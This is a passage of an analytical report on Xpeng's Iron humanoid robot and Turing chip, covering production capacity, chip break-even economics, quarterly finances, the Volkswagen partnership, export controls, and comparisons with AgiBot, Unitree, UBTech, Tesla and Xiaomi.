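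But Xpeng also narrowed its promise. It now refers to "hardware mass production", which suggests that the body will be ready before all the software is. The company plans to add abilities through updates, as it does with its cars. Updates work well for adding a new language or improving a museum tour, but they can't fix a hand whose motors are too weak, so Xpeng must be confident in the body before it builds thousands.

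The first jobs have also changed a little. In September, they included inspections, handling small items and receiving customers, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). The November plan starts with shop and tour guides, then adds staff training, livestreaming and hosting events. The jobs in the November plan all mainly involve talking, which fits He Xiaopeng's comment about the hands.

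Iron is due in Xpeng's shops in the first quarter of 2027 and due to launch in the second, but it is unclear when outside customers can buy one. 凤凰网 reported sales and deliveries in the second quarter, but according to 孙, Gu Hongdi said outside sales would come in the second half. Gu may have meant sales abroad, or Xpeng may present the robot some months before it sells many.

### How many robots Xpeng could build and who would use them

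At full capacity, a finished robot can leave the line every 150 seconds, though each one takes longer than that to build. That is 24 an hour, or about 48,000 a year with one eight-hour shift a day for 250 days.

Kitson (2026) reported in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* that Gu Hongdi wants to sell tens of thousands of robots in 2027. At full speed, the line could assemble 20,000 in about 104 single-shift days. Final assembly is therefore unlikely to limit production, but the supply of joints and hands might.

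Finding work for the robots looks harder. He Xiaopeng expects about 98% of them to go to outside business partners. If Xpeng made 20,000, it would have to sell about 19,600, or nearly 2,200 a month if sales began in April and almost 3,300 a month if they began in July. Xpeng hasn't announced orders on anything like this scale, and the shop trials meant to convince buyers will have run for only a few months.

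He Xiaopeng's longer-term forecast, made in July, is much higher, at one million robots sold by 2030, according to *Race against Tesla* (Ren, 2026). One line running day and night from 2027 to the end of 2030 would make about 840,000, so Xpeng would need more lines or a faster one. It can add capacity fairly predictably, but that wouldn't make the robots useful to a hotel or museum. Unsold robots would be expensive to store and would soon be out of date.

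Each Iron robot will cost more than 300,000 yuan. Spread over four years, that is more than 75,000 yuan a year before repairs and subscriptions. A museum might pay this if Iron did most of one guide's work, but probably not if a guide had to walk beside it. Making more robots should lower the cost of each one, but how much human help they need depends on the software.

### Plans for homes

Gu Hongdi expects Iron to enter homes within one to two years and help with chores (Kitson and Poultney, 2026, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*). In 2025, He Xiaopeng estimated much more cautiously that humanoids would need five to ten years to be safe and useful in homes on a large scale. The forecasts are compatible if Gu Hongdi means a few early buyers, who could have the robot at home long before it is useful there.

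The longer estimate is more plausible for ordinary families. Household chores depend on the hands, Iron's least developed part, and kitchens vary. Homes also have stairs, pets and sleeping children, and no trained employee is there to press an emergency stop. Good results in Xpeng's shops would show that the robot can walk around people for months without hurting them, but would be little evidence that it can load a dishwasher.

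### Skills from other companies

Xpeng can't develop the skills for every job itself, so it is opening a platform for partners. Partners will be able to download packages of skills, adapt them, develop new ones and test them before a robot starts work. A Skills Store and a Model Store are meant to let developers earn money from what they make. Xpeng announced an earlier set of developer tools in 2025 and named the steelmaker Baosteel as a partner for industrial trials.

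A museum, for example, could download a guiding skill, add facts about its exhibits and walk Iron through the galleries once to make a map. It might not need a robotics engineer, because the new material is mostly text. Teaching Iron to restock the gift shop would be much harder, because someone would have to record many examples of hands picking up mugs and postcards, train a model on them and test how often Iron drops things.

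The store will therefore probably fill first with skills for talking and guiding, which make little use of an expensive humanoid body. Developers also tend to wait until there are enough robots to sell to, while customers wait until there are enough skills. Xpeng could end this wait by developing several useful skills itself, and its own shops are a good place to try them.

Physical skills also carry a risk that phone apps don't, because a badly trained skill could swing the robot's arm into a visitor. Xpeng will need to test partners' skills on real robots and keep the motion monitor out of their control, so that its limits on speed and force apply whichever skill is running.

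## Costs, customers and suppliers

Xpeng has to cover the cost of the Turing chip through its cars, because Iron will use very few chips and chip sales to other companies are at an early stage. Xpeng no longer buys Nvidia processors for its new cars, but it still depends on an outside factory to make the Turing, on memory suppliers, and on Nvidia chips to train its models.

### The accounts for the third quarter of 2026

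Xpeng's gross profit, or revenue minus the direct cost of its cars and services, was 4.60 billion yuan in the third quarter. It spent 5.63 billion yuan on research, sales and administration. Some smaller gains reduced its operating loss to 750 million yuan, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏三季度收入创新高仍亏8.7亿，四季度要卖近17万辆能否兑现* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Car sales | Services and other income |
|---|---|---|
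| Revenue | 21.63 billion yuan | 2.65 billion yuan |
| Gross margin | 13.1% | 67.1% |
| Gross profit (calculated) | 2.83 billion yuan | 1.78 billion yuan |

Services brought in 11% of revenue but almost 39% of gross profit. They include development work for other companies, mainly Volkswagen, and carbon credits, which Xpeng sells to carmakers that build too few electric cars. Volkswagen pays when a project reaches a milestone, so this income is uneven. 孙 reported that there was a large milestone in the second quarter but none of that size in the third. The gross margin on services dropped from 75.1% to 67.1% between those quarters, which on 2.65 billion yuan of revenue reduces gross profit by about 210 million yuan.

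Services revenue was still higher than the 2.33 billion yuan that XPENG reported for the third quarter of 2025. But the company attributes the growth mainly to carbon credits, which depend on government policy and are a poor measure of demand for its technology.

Xpeng could cover its operating loss by selling more cars. It made about 23,900 yuan of gross profit per car, so another 31,000 cars would have covered the loss if other costs had stayed the same. It expects to deliver at least 50,000 more cars in the fourth quarter than in the third. However, many will be the cheap Mona L05, and management expects a slightly lower margin. If gross profit fell to 20,000 yuan per car, total gross profit would rise by only about 600 million yuan.

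黄 reported that He Xiaopeng wants the car business to become profitable and have positive cash flow so that it can fund physical AI. Xpeng can afford to wait for some time, since it had 45.4 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. However, 7.25 billion yuan of that was restricted, and its bank loans had grown by about 8 billion yuan since December to 20.7 billion.

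Outside investors are also paying for part of the robot work. The August funding round valued the robot unit at more than $6.3 billion (Monika, 2026, *XPENG posts record Q3 revenue and vehicle deliveries*). The new investors' $900 million therefore bought them roughly a seventh of the unit, while Xpeng kept control.

The quarterly results don't divide research spending between cars, robots and chips, so they don't show what the Turing cost to develop.

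### When designing a chip pays

A company that designs a chip spends a large sum before it can use one. It pays for engineers, design software, test chips and the masks that a factory uses to print the circuits. After that, each chip should cost less than a bought one, because a supplier's price includes its profit and a share of its own development costs. The number of chips needed to recover the initial spending is

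break-even volume = development cost ÷ (price of a bought chip − cost of making one).

Xpeng has not published these costs, so the example below assumes that development cost 4 billion yuan, about four months of the company's total research spending at the current rate. Based on Xpeng's forecast, 凤凰网 calculated that the company would deliver 453,000 to 458,000 cars in 2026. At 455,000 cars a year and an assumed average of 1.5 chips per car, Xpeng would use 682,500 chips a year.

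| Assumed saving per chip | Break-even volume | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 yuan | 8 million chips | 11.7 years |
| 1,000 yuan | 4 million chips | 5.9 years |
| 2,000 yuan | 2 million chips | 2.9 years |
| 4,000 yuan | 1 million chips | 1.5 years |

Xpeng's designers wanted the Turing to stay competitive for five years. To recover 4 billion yuan in that time, Xpeng would have to save about 1,170 yuan per chip.

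The simple formula leaves out the cost of the engineers who keep writing software for the chip. If that cost is 300 million yuan a year, breaking even with a saving of 2,000 yuan takes 3.8 years instead of 2.9.

It can also overstate the saving if Xpeng uses more of its own chips than it would have bought. Suppose a Turing costs 1,500 yuan to make and a comparable Nvidia chip costs 3,500. Replacing one Nvidia chip with one Turing saves 2,000 yuan. But if a car uses three Turings to do the work of two Nvidia chips, Xpeng saves only 2,500 yuan per car, or about 833 per Turing.

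Xpeng's co-president Gu Hongdi told CNBC that the Turing chip has a cost advantage over the chips it replaced, according to 凤凰网科技. He may have meant only the cost of each chip, excluding development.

Gu also said that every car Xpeng now sells has a Turing chip. That goes further than Caixin's April report that only the middle and upper trims of the Mona M03 had switched to it. But buyers of Xpeng's cheaper cars seem to want the chip. The L05 starts at 139,800 yuan, and 98% of its buyers have chosen the Max or Ultra SE versions, which have advanced driver assistance. High demand for these versions helps Xpeng recover the cost of the chip sooner.

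Xpeng can't undo what it has already spent on the Turing, so it should keep using the chip as long as making one costs less than buying an equivalent, even if the savings never add up to the 4 billion yuan in this example. The break-even calculation matters more for the Turing's successor, because Xpeng can still decide how much to spend on that.

### What Iron adds

A thousand Iron robots would use 3,000 chips, or 0.3% of the million a year that Xpeng was aiming for in March. A saving of 2,000 yuan per chip would then recover 6 million yuan of the assumed 4 billion yuan cost. Even 20,000 robots would use 60,000 chips, about as many as 40,000 cars averaging 1.5 each.

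Sharing a chip benefits Iron more than it benefits the cars. If a company spent 4 billion yuan designing a chip and used it only in 1,000 robots, development would add 4 million yuan to the cost of each robot. Iron is due to sell for a little over 300,000 yuan, which is possible only because car sales cover the cost of developing the chip.

A rival robot maker can also avoid designing a chip by buying one from Nvidia. Compared with that rival, Xpeng would save 6,000 yuan on the three chips in each Iron in this example, or about 2% of the robot's price. Control over supply may be worth more than this saving, because Xpeng can reserve Turing chips for Iron and ask its own designers for features that a robot needs, while a small robot company has little influence over what Nvidia makes.

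Shared software could save more than the shared chip. When an investor asked about robot prices in November 2025, Xpeng's management said that software accounts for more than half of a robot but only 10% to 20% of a car, according to Dolphin Research's *XPeng (3Q25 Minutes)* (2025). If that is roughly right, Iron's cost depends heavily on how much of the car teams' AI work Xpeng can reuse, but the models that control the robot's movement appear to be mostly separate from those in the cars.

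### Volkswagen

Volkswagen owns shares in Xpeng and is its most important technology customer. In November 2025, Xpeng said Volkswagen had chosen the Turing chip for two mid-size cars the companies were developing together. Xpeng was already supplying chips for pre-production test cars. It expected a little chip revenue from the fourth quarter of 2025, and more after the two cars went into production in early 2026. It also said Volkswagen would be the first customer for VLA 2.0.

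Gu said in an interview that Volkswagen was using the Turing chip in cars for China by December 2026, according to TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of cars or chips, or mention the VLA 2.0 driving model. A carmaker could buy the chip and run other software on it, so Volkswagen's use of the chip is better established than its use of the model.

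Xpeng's quarterly figures don't show chip sales separately. Most of Volkswagen's payments so far have probably been for development work. In November 2025, Xpeng expected its 2026 income from technical cooperation to be about the same as in 2025, provided it met its milestones. Development fees are very profitable but stop when a project ends, while chip sales continue as long as the car sells.

Even moderate sales by Volkswagen would matter more to the chip business than Iron does. If the two models sold a combined 100,000 cars a year, each with one Turing chip, they would use as many chips as about 33,000 robots. Xpeng would also profit from each chip, which would help recover the development cost.

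Volkswagen is considering using the vehicle software architecture it developed with Xpeng in mainstream European models, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen considers taking Xpeng-developed vehicle architecture to Europe* (2026). This architecture connects and controls the car's electronics, so Volkswagen could adopt it in Europe without buying the Turing chip.

Volkswagen also has reasons to limit its dependence on Xpeng. *Volkswagen und Xpeng*, an article in the Austrian trade magazine INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN, described Xpeng as a technology partner that is becoming a rival in Europe. In November 2025, Volkswagen announced that Carizon, its joint venture with the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics, would develop a driving chip. If that chip succeeds, Volkswagen may not need the Turing for later models.

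### Selling to other companies

Xpeng launched XPENG AI ENGINEERING in October 2026 to sell its technology to other carmakers and large parts suppliers. It offers complete vehicle platforms, driving software, Turing chips, batteries, motors and factory tools, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Presents XPENG AI ENGINEERING, Opens Smart Vehicle and Physical AI Partnerships* (2026). One product, the AI BOX, can run a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

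The factory tools may be the easiest part to sell. Xpeng says they cut inspection time by 41 minutes per car and the yearly cost of electrical testing on a production line by 95%. A customer could check those claims in its own factory within weeks, but finding out whether a driving system is safer than a rival's could take years.

Xpeng has set up a sales team for the new business and is in talks with potential partners in China and abroad. Gu plans to sell the Turing to robot makers as well as carmakers, but Volkswagen is the only outside user he named.

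Xpeng competes with many of the companies it wants as customers. A carmaker that buys Xpeng's driving software may have to show Xpeng its plans for new models years ahead, and it might worry that Xpeng would supply its own cars first in a chip shortage. Horizon and Nvidia have an advantage because they don't sell cars. Long contracts with guaranteed deliveries would help reassure these buyers, as would evidence that Volkswagen receives new software as soon as Xpeng's own cars do.

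Xpeng could also license its AI models to other companies. Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026) described a future in which Xpeng earns a share when a German company sells a robot arm or a Japanese company delivers an unmanned boat that uses Xpeng's WorldGPT model. Licensing could be very profitable because another copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, but every new type of machine needs its own data and safety tests, which cost money.

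### The driving subscription

From the second quarter of 2027, buyers of new Xpeng cars are due to pay for driver assistance by subscription. The yearly income depends on the number of new cars, the share of owners who subscribe and the fee. For example, if Xpeng sells 500,000 cars in a year and 30% of owners subscribe for a full year, 150,000 owners would pay the fee.

| Assumed monthly fee | Yearly income from one year's cars | Share of Xpeng's yearly research spending |
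|---|---|---|
| 100 yuan | 180 million yuan | 1.6% |
| 500 yuan | 900 million yuan | 7.9% |

The last column uses third-quarter research spending multiplied by four. Income would grow as each year's buyers joined earlier ones. At 500 yuan a month, it would reach 3.6 billion yuan a year after four years if nobody cancelled.

Part of the subscription income would replace money that Xpeng already receives, since the price of a car now includes driver assistance. Buyers may expect a cheaper car if they have to pay for the software later. Cutting the price by 3,000 yuan on 500,000 cars a year would cost Xpeng 1.5 billion yuan annually, more than the subscription would bring in at first.

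Xpeng also has to put the chips in every car before it knows who will subscribe. At 1,500 yuan per chip and 1.5 chips per car, the chips cost 2,250 yuan per car. If 30% of owners subscribe, the cost is 7,500 yuan per subscriber. A fee of 100 yuan a month would take more than six years to cover that cost, and a fee of 500 yuan would take 15 months. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the chips can also improve emergency braking or run the cockpit for people who don't subscribe.

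黄 reported that He Xiaopeng expects much stronger demand if NGP reaches Level 4 in private cars. This is plausible, because an owner who can safely read or work while the car drives gets far more for the fee than one who must keep watching the road. But Xpeng might then have to pay for crashes that are now the driver's responsibility.

### Manufacturing and memory

Xpeng designs the Turing chip but relies on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce it. Xpeng has therefore swapped its dependence on Nvidia for a more direct dependence on a chip factory. The reports of Gu's interview don't identify the foundry.

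US export controls can apply even if that factory is outside the United States, because they cover advanced chips made with American technology for Chinese companies. Under the October 2023 rules, a chip's score is its TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, or an exemption if it isn't meant for data centres.

If Xpeng's 750 TOPS rating is for 8-bit numbers, a Turing chip would score 750 × 8 = 6,000, which is above the limit. But the American rules don't count speed gained by skipping zeros. If that gain doubled the rating, the score would be 375 × 8 = 3,000. Xpeng's published rating doesn't show which calculation is right.

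Xpeng has received at least 200,000 chips, so American export rules have not stopped production, though a future change could. In January 2025, the United States tightened its checks on foundries, which must presume that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer is restricted unless an approved company confirms otherwise. Xpeng couldn't switch foundries quickly, because engineers would have to adapt the design to a new manufacturing process and test it again. A Chinese foundry would be less exposed to American licensing, but export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so a chip made there might be larger, use more power or be harder to get in large numbers.

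Memory prices are a more immediate problem. Demand from AI data centres has pushed them up, and Xpeng's management named memory as one of its cost pressures for 2027. If memory prices rose by 20 yuan per gigabyte, a G7 Ultra, which has 216 GB, would cost 4,320 yuan more to make, or 18% of Xpeng's average gross profit per car. Designing its own processor doesn't protect Xpeng from higher memory prices, and giving each chip so much memory increases their effect.

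Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory, and the Chinese company CXMT is a growing alternative. It isn't clear which of them supplies Xpeng. The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, but that type is mainly for data-centre chips. Cars normally use cheaper memory that those restrictions don't cover.

### The chips that train the models

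Gu's statement that Xpeng has stopped using Nvidia chips applies only to the cars it sells, since its researchers trained their models on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American restrictions on chip sales to China, but the October 2023 rules banned selling it there. Xpeng, or a cloud company that rents computers to it, probably bought these chips before then.

American policy on Nvidia's sales to China has changed several times, which makes it hard to plan a large new training centre. Xpeng already runs its X-World simulator on chips from Alibaba's T-Head. Training a large model on these chips would be harder, because hundreds of them would have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and Xpeng would have to adapt its training software.

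A shortage of training chips would affect both cars and robots, because the two businesses share computers. Xpeng would have to choose between the driving model its customers use now and the robot it hopes to sell later.

### The case for buying from Nvidia or Horizon

Nvidia and Horizon can spread the cost of a chip over many carmakers. Their customers avoid the risk of a failed design and can switch when a better chip appears, while Xpeng has to predict years ahead what its models will need. Nvidia also offers software tools that many engineers already know. A ban on Nvidia's sales to China wouldn't stop Horizon, a Chinese company, from supplying Xpeng, although Horizon too relies on outside foundries.

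Gu replies that Xpeng can fit its software, models and hardware closely together and control its own costs and supply. He considers this especially valuable for a company that sells several kinds of product worldwide. The cost argument is sound if Xpeng sells enough cars. The supply argument is only partly right. Xpeng no longer has to accept Nvidia's prices and release dates, but it still needs a foundry and memory suppliers, which may give better terms to a much larger buyer such as Nvidia.

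If the supply of Turing chips failed, Xpeng could return to Nvidia chips for some cars, because VLA 2.0 Lite runs on an Orin-X.

A small carmaker has a much stronger case for buying chips. Under the same assumptions as before, a company making 50,000 cars a year would need almost 27 years to recover 4 billion yuan by saving 2,000 yuan per chip. Companies of that size are natural customers for the Turing, but Nvidia and Horizon want their business too.

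## Xpeng among Chinese makers of humanoid robots

Xpeng appears to be the only Chinese carmaker about to sell a humanoid robot that runs on its own driving chip. It has not sold any yet, while AgiBot and Unitree, two Chinese robot specialists that don't make cars, each shipped more than 10,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Both use Nvidia chips in some of their robots. Their sales are the main evidence that a robot maker can do well without Xpeng's approach.

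### How many robots the specialists ship

AgiBot, from Shanghai, sells robots for shows, reception work and factories. Unitree, from Hangzhou, began with robot dogs and now sells small, cheap humanoids, mostly to researchers. UBTech, from Shenzhen, makes larger robots, mainly for car and electronics factories.

The 2025 figures in the table are estimates by the research firm Omdia, as reported by TechNode (2026). Those for the first half of 2026 come from Counterpoint Research (2026). The third-quarter figures are the market shares in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) multiplied by Counterpoint's total of 16,000 robots, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

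| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | 970 | 3,200 |
| Xpeng | Iron not on sale | Iron not on sale | Iron not on sale |

UBTech's share of the world market rose from about 4% to almost 20% in a single quarter, so a company can climb the ranking quickly. That is encouraging for Xpeng, though UBTech already had factory customers and years of experience delivering robots. AgiBot's shipments fell slightly over the same period, from an average of 4,850 a quarter to about 4,600.

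### What the counts include

Shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The table combines figures from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | Coverage |
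|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 | China |

The last figure, for six months in one country, is higher than Counterpoint's 38,000 for the whole world over nine months. The published summaries don't fully define "humanoid" or "shipment", but three differences could explain much of the gap.

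Counts of humanoid robots differ in the shapes and sizes they include. Counterpoint's humanoid figures include Galbot, a Beijing company whose S1 robot has two arms but moves on wheels instead of legs. UBTech's own accounts count only "full-size" humanoids, while Unitree's popular G1 is about 1.3 metres tall.

Estimates also differ in when they count a robot. For 2025, Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) counted installations. Even a single company's total can vary. In January, Omdia estimated Unitree's total at 4,200, but by June Fortune (2026) was citing Omdia for a figure above 5,000. Unitree's prospectus gave 5,215 sales, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

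The third is whether a maker's own use counts. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China include only sales to outside customers, and leave out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that a company makes for itself, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). By that definition, Xpeng could put hundreds of Iron robots in its own shops in early 2027 and none would count as sales. A count of all robots that leave the factory might include them.

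Market shares are more reliable than totals. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research ranked the same five companies in the same order for the first half of 2026, and both put Unitree's share at 31%.

### Customers and prices

The next table compares Iron with robots from four specialist robot makers. The customer information comes mainly from Counterpoint and the prices from Modern Robotics & A.I. In August 2025, Nvidia named all four specialists among the first Chinese companies to adopt its robot computer, Jetson Thor, though their cheaper robots often use other chips.

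| Maker | Main customers | Price | On-board chip | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Theme parks, event rental firms, factories | No list price, sold through partners | Jetson Thor in the G2 | Own, the GO series |
| Unitree | Universities, laboratories, entertainment | $4,900 to $29,900 before tax | Nvidia Jetson in research versions | Own, though many buyers write their own software |
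| UBTech | Car and electronics makers | No list price | Nvidia Jetson Thor adopter | Own |
| Galbot | Shops, pharmacies, factories | No list price | Nvidia Jetson Thor adopter | Own, including VLA models |
| Xpeng | Its own shops first, then businesses | Above 300,000 yuan | Three Turing chips | Own |

Unitree's H2, its most expensive model in the table, costs roughly 202,000 yuan at about 6.75 yuan to the dollar. Iron will cost at least 50% more. It comes with elaborate hands, which robot makers often charge extra for, but a museum that wants a guide may not need them.

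Some customers will pay much more. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590.3 million yuan, or about 641,000 yuan each, including services. Unitree's humanoids averaged about 166,400 yuan in 2025. Iron's price is therefore reasonable if it can do the paid work that UBTech's customers expect, but high if buyers mainly want a talking attraction.

Xpeng has chosen a growing market, service and guidance, for Iron's first job. Service and guidance robots made up about 19% of shipments in the first half of 2026, or roughly 4,200 robots, by Counterpoint's count. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

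Xpeng's rivals are already moving into customer-facing work. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Galbot says it has deployed more than 1,200 robots, some of them in about 200 shops across nearly 50 Chinese cities. UBTech has launched a reception and guidance robot, the U1. The Chinese carmaker Chery began putting its humanoid sales robot, Mornine, in dealerships in 2025.

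AgiBot also backs a rental service, which lets a business try a robot for an event without buying one. Xpeng is considering subscriptions based on how much AI processing a customer uses, TechWeb reported. Subscriptions could lower the starting price, but they may make a robot that talks to visitors all day expensive to run.

### Which carmakers' chips run robots

Several carmakers design their own driving chips, but few put them in humanoids.

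| Carmaker | Own driving chip | Humanoid robot | Chip's use in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpeng | Turing | Iron, due on sale in 2027 | Yes |
| Tesla | AI4 and earlier chips | Optimus, in limited numbers | Yes |
| Nio | Shenji NX9031 | None on sale | None known |
| Li Auto | M100, planned for cars from 2026 | Plans announced in January 2026 | None shown publicly |
| Xiaomi | None, uses Nvidia | Prototype shown in 2022 | Not applicable |

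Li Auto is the most likely to copy Xpeng, because it has both a chip and a plan for a humanoid. Nio could probably adapt its chip too, but it has less reason to try because Li Bin thinks the car is the most valuable form of physical AI. BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, has taken a cheaper route into humanoids by investing in AgiBot.

A specialist robot maker can buy a powerful chip instead of designing one. When Nvidia's Jetson Thor went on sale in August 2025, each module cost $2,999 in orders of 1,000. That is about 20,000 yuan, or less than 7% of Iron's price. Even if Xpeng got its Turing chips for free, it could undercut a similar robot with a Thor by only about 7%.

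Nvidia rates Thor at 2,070 trillion operations a second, and the rating for Iron's three Turing chips is 2,250. The two ratings aren't comparable, because Nvidia's figure uses 4-bit numbers and counts the extra speed from skipping zeros. There is no public evidence that Iron's computer runs a robot model faster than a computer its rivals can buy.

Tesla is the closest foreign comparison to Xpeng. It also uses its own driving chip in its robot, Optimus, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that the simulator it developed for driving also worked for Optimus. Tesla has a far larger fleet of cars than Xpeng but was not well ahead in winning robot customers by 2025, which suggests that sharing technology between cars and robots is not enough to win them.

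Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer that year, according to Fortune. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of installations, which would be close to 800 robots, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Installation counts could include many robots that nobody bought, because Tesla used Optimus mostly in its own buildings.

### Xiaomi's model for cars and robots

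Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, buys its driving chips from Nvidia, but it shares one kind of AI model between cars and robots more fully than Xpeng does in its published work. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, from November 2026, describes a model that generates video of what a car's or a robot's cameras would see next, while Xpeng's published simulators for driving and for robots are separate.

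The team started from Wan 2.2, the public video model that Xpeng also used for X-World, and trained it on 12.6 million short clips. Of these, 5.4 million showed driving, 3.6 million showed robots or first-person handling of objects, and nearly all the rest were general video. Some of the driving clips came from Xiaomi's own cars. The team used public collections, including one from AgiBot, for the robot clips.

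Training had three stages:

1. The model learned from all the material, with one camera view at a time.
2. It learned to handle up to seven cameras and to follow instructions. For a car, these include the positions of lanes and other vehicles. For a robot, they include a drawing of the arm in each position it is about to take.
3. The team trained it separately for each use, which produced one set of final values for seven-camera driving and another for three-camera robots.

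This resembles the way Xpeng's team made TuringPAI, with a common starting model and separate versions at the end. The two companies also use similar methods to save computing time. If a model has *N* cameras and *T* moments in time, comparing every view at every moment with every other takes work proportional to *N*²*T*². Xiaomi's model instead alternates between layers that compare moments from one camera and layers that compare cameras at one moment, which takes

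*TN*(*N* + *T*).

With seven cameras and 20 moments, the amount falls from 19,600 to 3,780. Xiaomi also uses linear attention in four of every five layers that compare moments, much as Xpeng does in TuringViT. Together, the changes made the main part of the video generator 3.7 times as fast on one Nvidia H20 chip. The linear layers alone worsened a standard measure of image quality by about 2%.

Before the final stage, the shared model beat six other video models on both halves of a test of physical AI. It scored 78.0 on driving and 77.1 on robots, while the next-best scores were 77.4 and 77.0. On TriWorldBench, a harder test in which a model must predict what three robot cameras will see, the robot version came fourth of six with 64.79, behind the winner, CausalWM, with 66.04. The robot version was the best of the six at making the arm follow the right path.

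So a single model trained first on both kinds of video can perform about as well as good specialist models. These comparisons don't show whether the driving clips helped the robot version, because the other models differ in many ways besides their training data.

Another Xiaomi team has reported somewhat better evidence of such a benefit. In November 2025 it released MiMo-Embodied, a vision-language model trained on both driving and robot tasks, and reported that each kind of training improved results on the other. The main tests involved understanding scenes and making plans, so they don't show that training on driving helps a robot learn physical skills such as gripping a cup.

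Xiaomi's team also ran six versions of its driving software through the simulator and compared the results with road tests. The two sets of results were closely correlated, at 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking (1 would be perfect). Six versions are too few to measure the correlation precisely, but a simulator that can identify the better driving model is valuable even if its images have faults.

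Xpeng is not the only company building AI for cars and robots on a common foundation. Its chip is the more unusual part of its approach, and Xiaomi's work shows that a company can share models between cars and robots without such a chip.

### The case for integration

He Xiaopeng argues for developing every layer in-house, which lets a company change a joint, the program that controls it and the chip that runs the program without negotiating with three suppliers.

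Counterpoint's analysts partly agree. They expect robot makers to compete more on how well they connect models, customers' tasks, data collection and updates than on a single model's performance or the speed of expansion. But their leading example is AgiBot, which has its own models, a data business and a rental service, yet buys chips and doesn't make cars. Integrating data and software may therefore matter a great deal, but a robot maker may not need to own every part.

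Manufacturing gives a carmaker a clearer advantage. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, setting up supply chains and maintaining robots for years are separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Xpeng already sets up supply chains and provides long-term maintenance for its cars.

The specialists are catching up, however. AgiBot had made 20,000 robots by September 2026, the month the first Iron came off Xpeng's new line. Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key parts for humanoids, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). A specialist can therefore buy many parts from companies experienced in mass production. AgiBot and UBTech also work in car and electronics factories, whose owners will insist on reliable machines. Xpeng's advantage in quality,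 if it has one, cannot be measured without failure rates for Iron and its rivals.

Xpeng also controls its own updates, while a specialist robot maker that uses Nvidia's chips may have to wait for Nvidia's updates and could lose its supply of chips if the United States blocks Nvidia's sales to China.

That risk is serious, but specialists can buy robot chips from Chinese companies such as D-Robotics, which grew out of Horizon Robotics. Xpeng also wants to sell the Turing to these specialists, though Iron would then not be the only robot to use it.

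### Why integration may not decide the race

One reason for scepticism is what robots still can't do. Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that the hand and forearm accounted for most of the engineering difficulty in Tesla's Optimus robot. Tesla had its own chip, driving data and factories, but they had not solved that problem.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that humanoids would not learn dexterity just by watching people. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that video doesn't record what they detect. Iron has more than 1,500 touch points on its whole body. The number of sensors isn't a direct measure of skill, but Brooks's argument applies strongly to car video, which doesn't show hands or record touch.

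Training data for robots is also scarce. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2025 of a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. If robots needed as many hours of data, or 876 million, a thousand Iron robots recording eight hours a day would take 300 years to collect it, and 20,000 would take 15. The comparison is rough because an hour of robot video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but it shows why robots working in a few shops won't collect enough data by themselves.

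Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then learning from the data they collect at work. Xpeng's plan to start in its own shops fits this advice. The specialists' practice of selling robots for narrow jobs also fits it, and they started earlier than Xpeng.

Their lead in useful data is probably smaller than their lead in shipments. IDC (2026) found that shows, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. A robot that repeats a dance collects little data that would help it serve customers, and a university that buys a G1 may not share its recordings with the manufacturer. AgiBot's president for Europe and the Americas said more than 1,000 of its robots were in Chinese factories, a small part of the 20,000 it had made. Xpeng will at least control the data its robots collect in its own shops.

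Xpeng must also divide its budget and its managers' attention among cars, driving software, robotaxis, chips, Iron and a flying-car business, which TechWeb reported has completed certification flights. Unitree concentrates on robots and made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. A bad year for cars could force Xpeng to cut spending on Iron.

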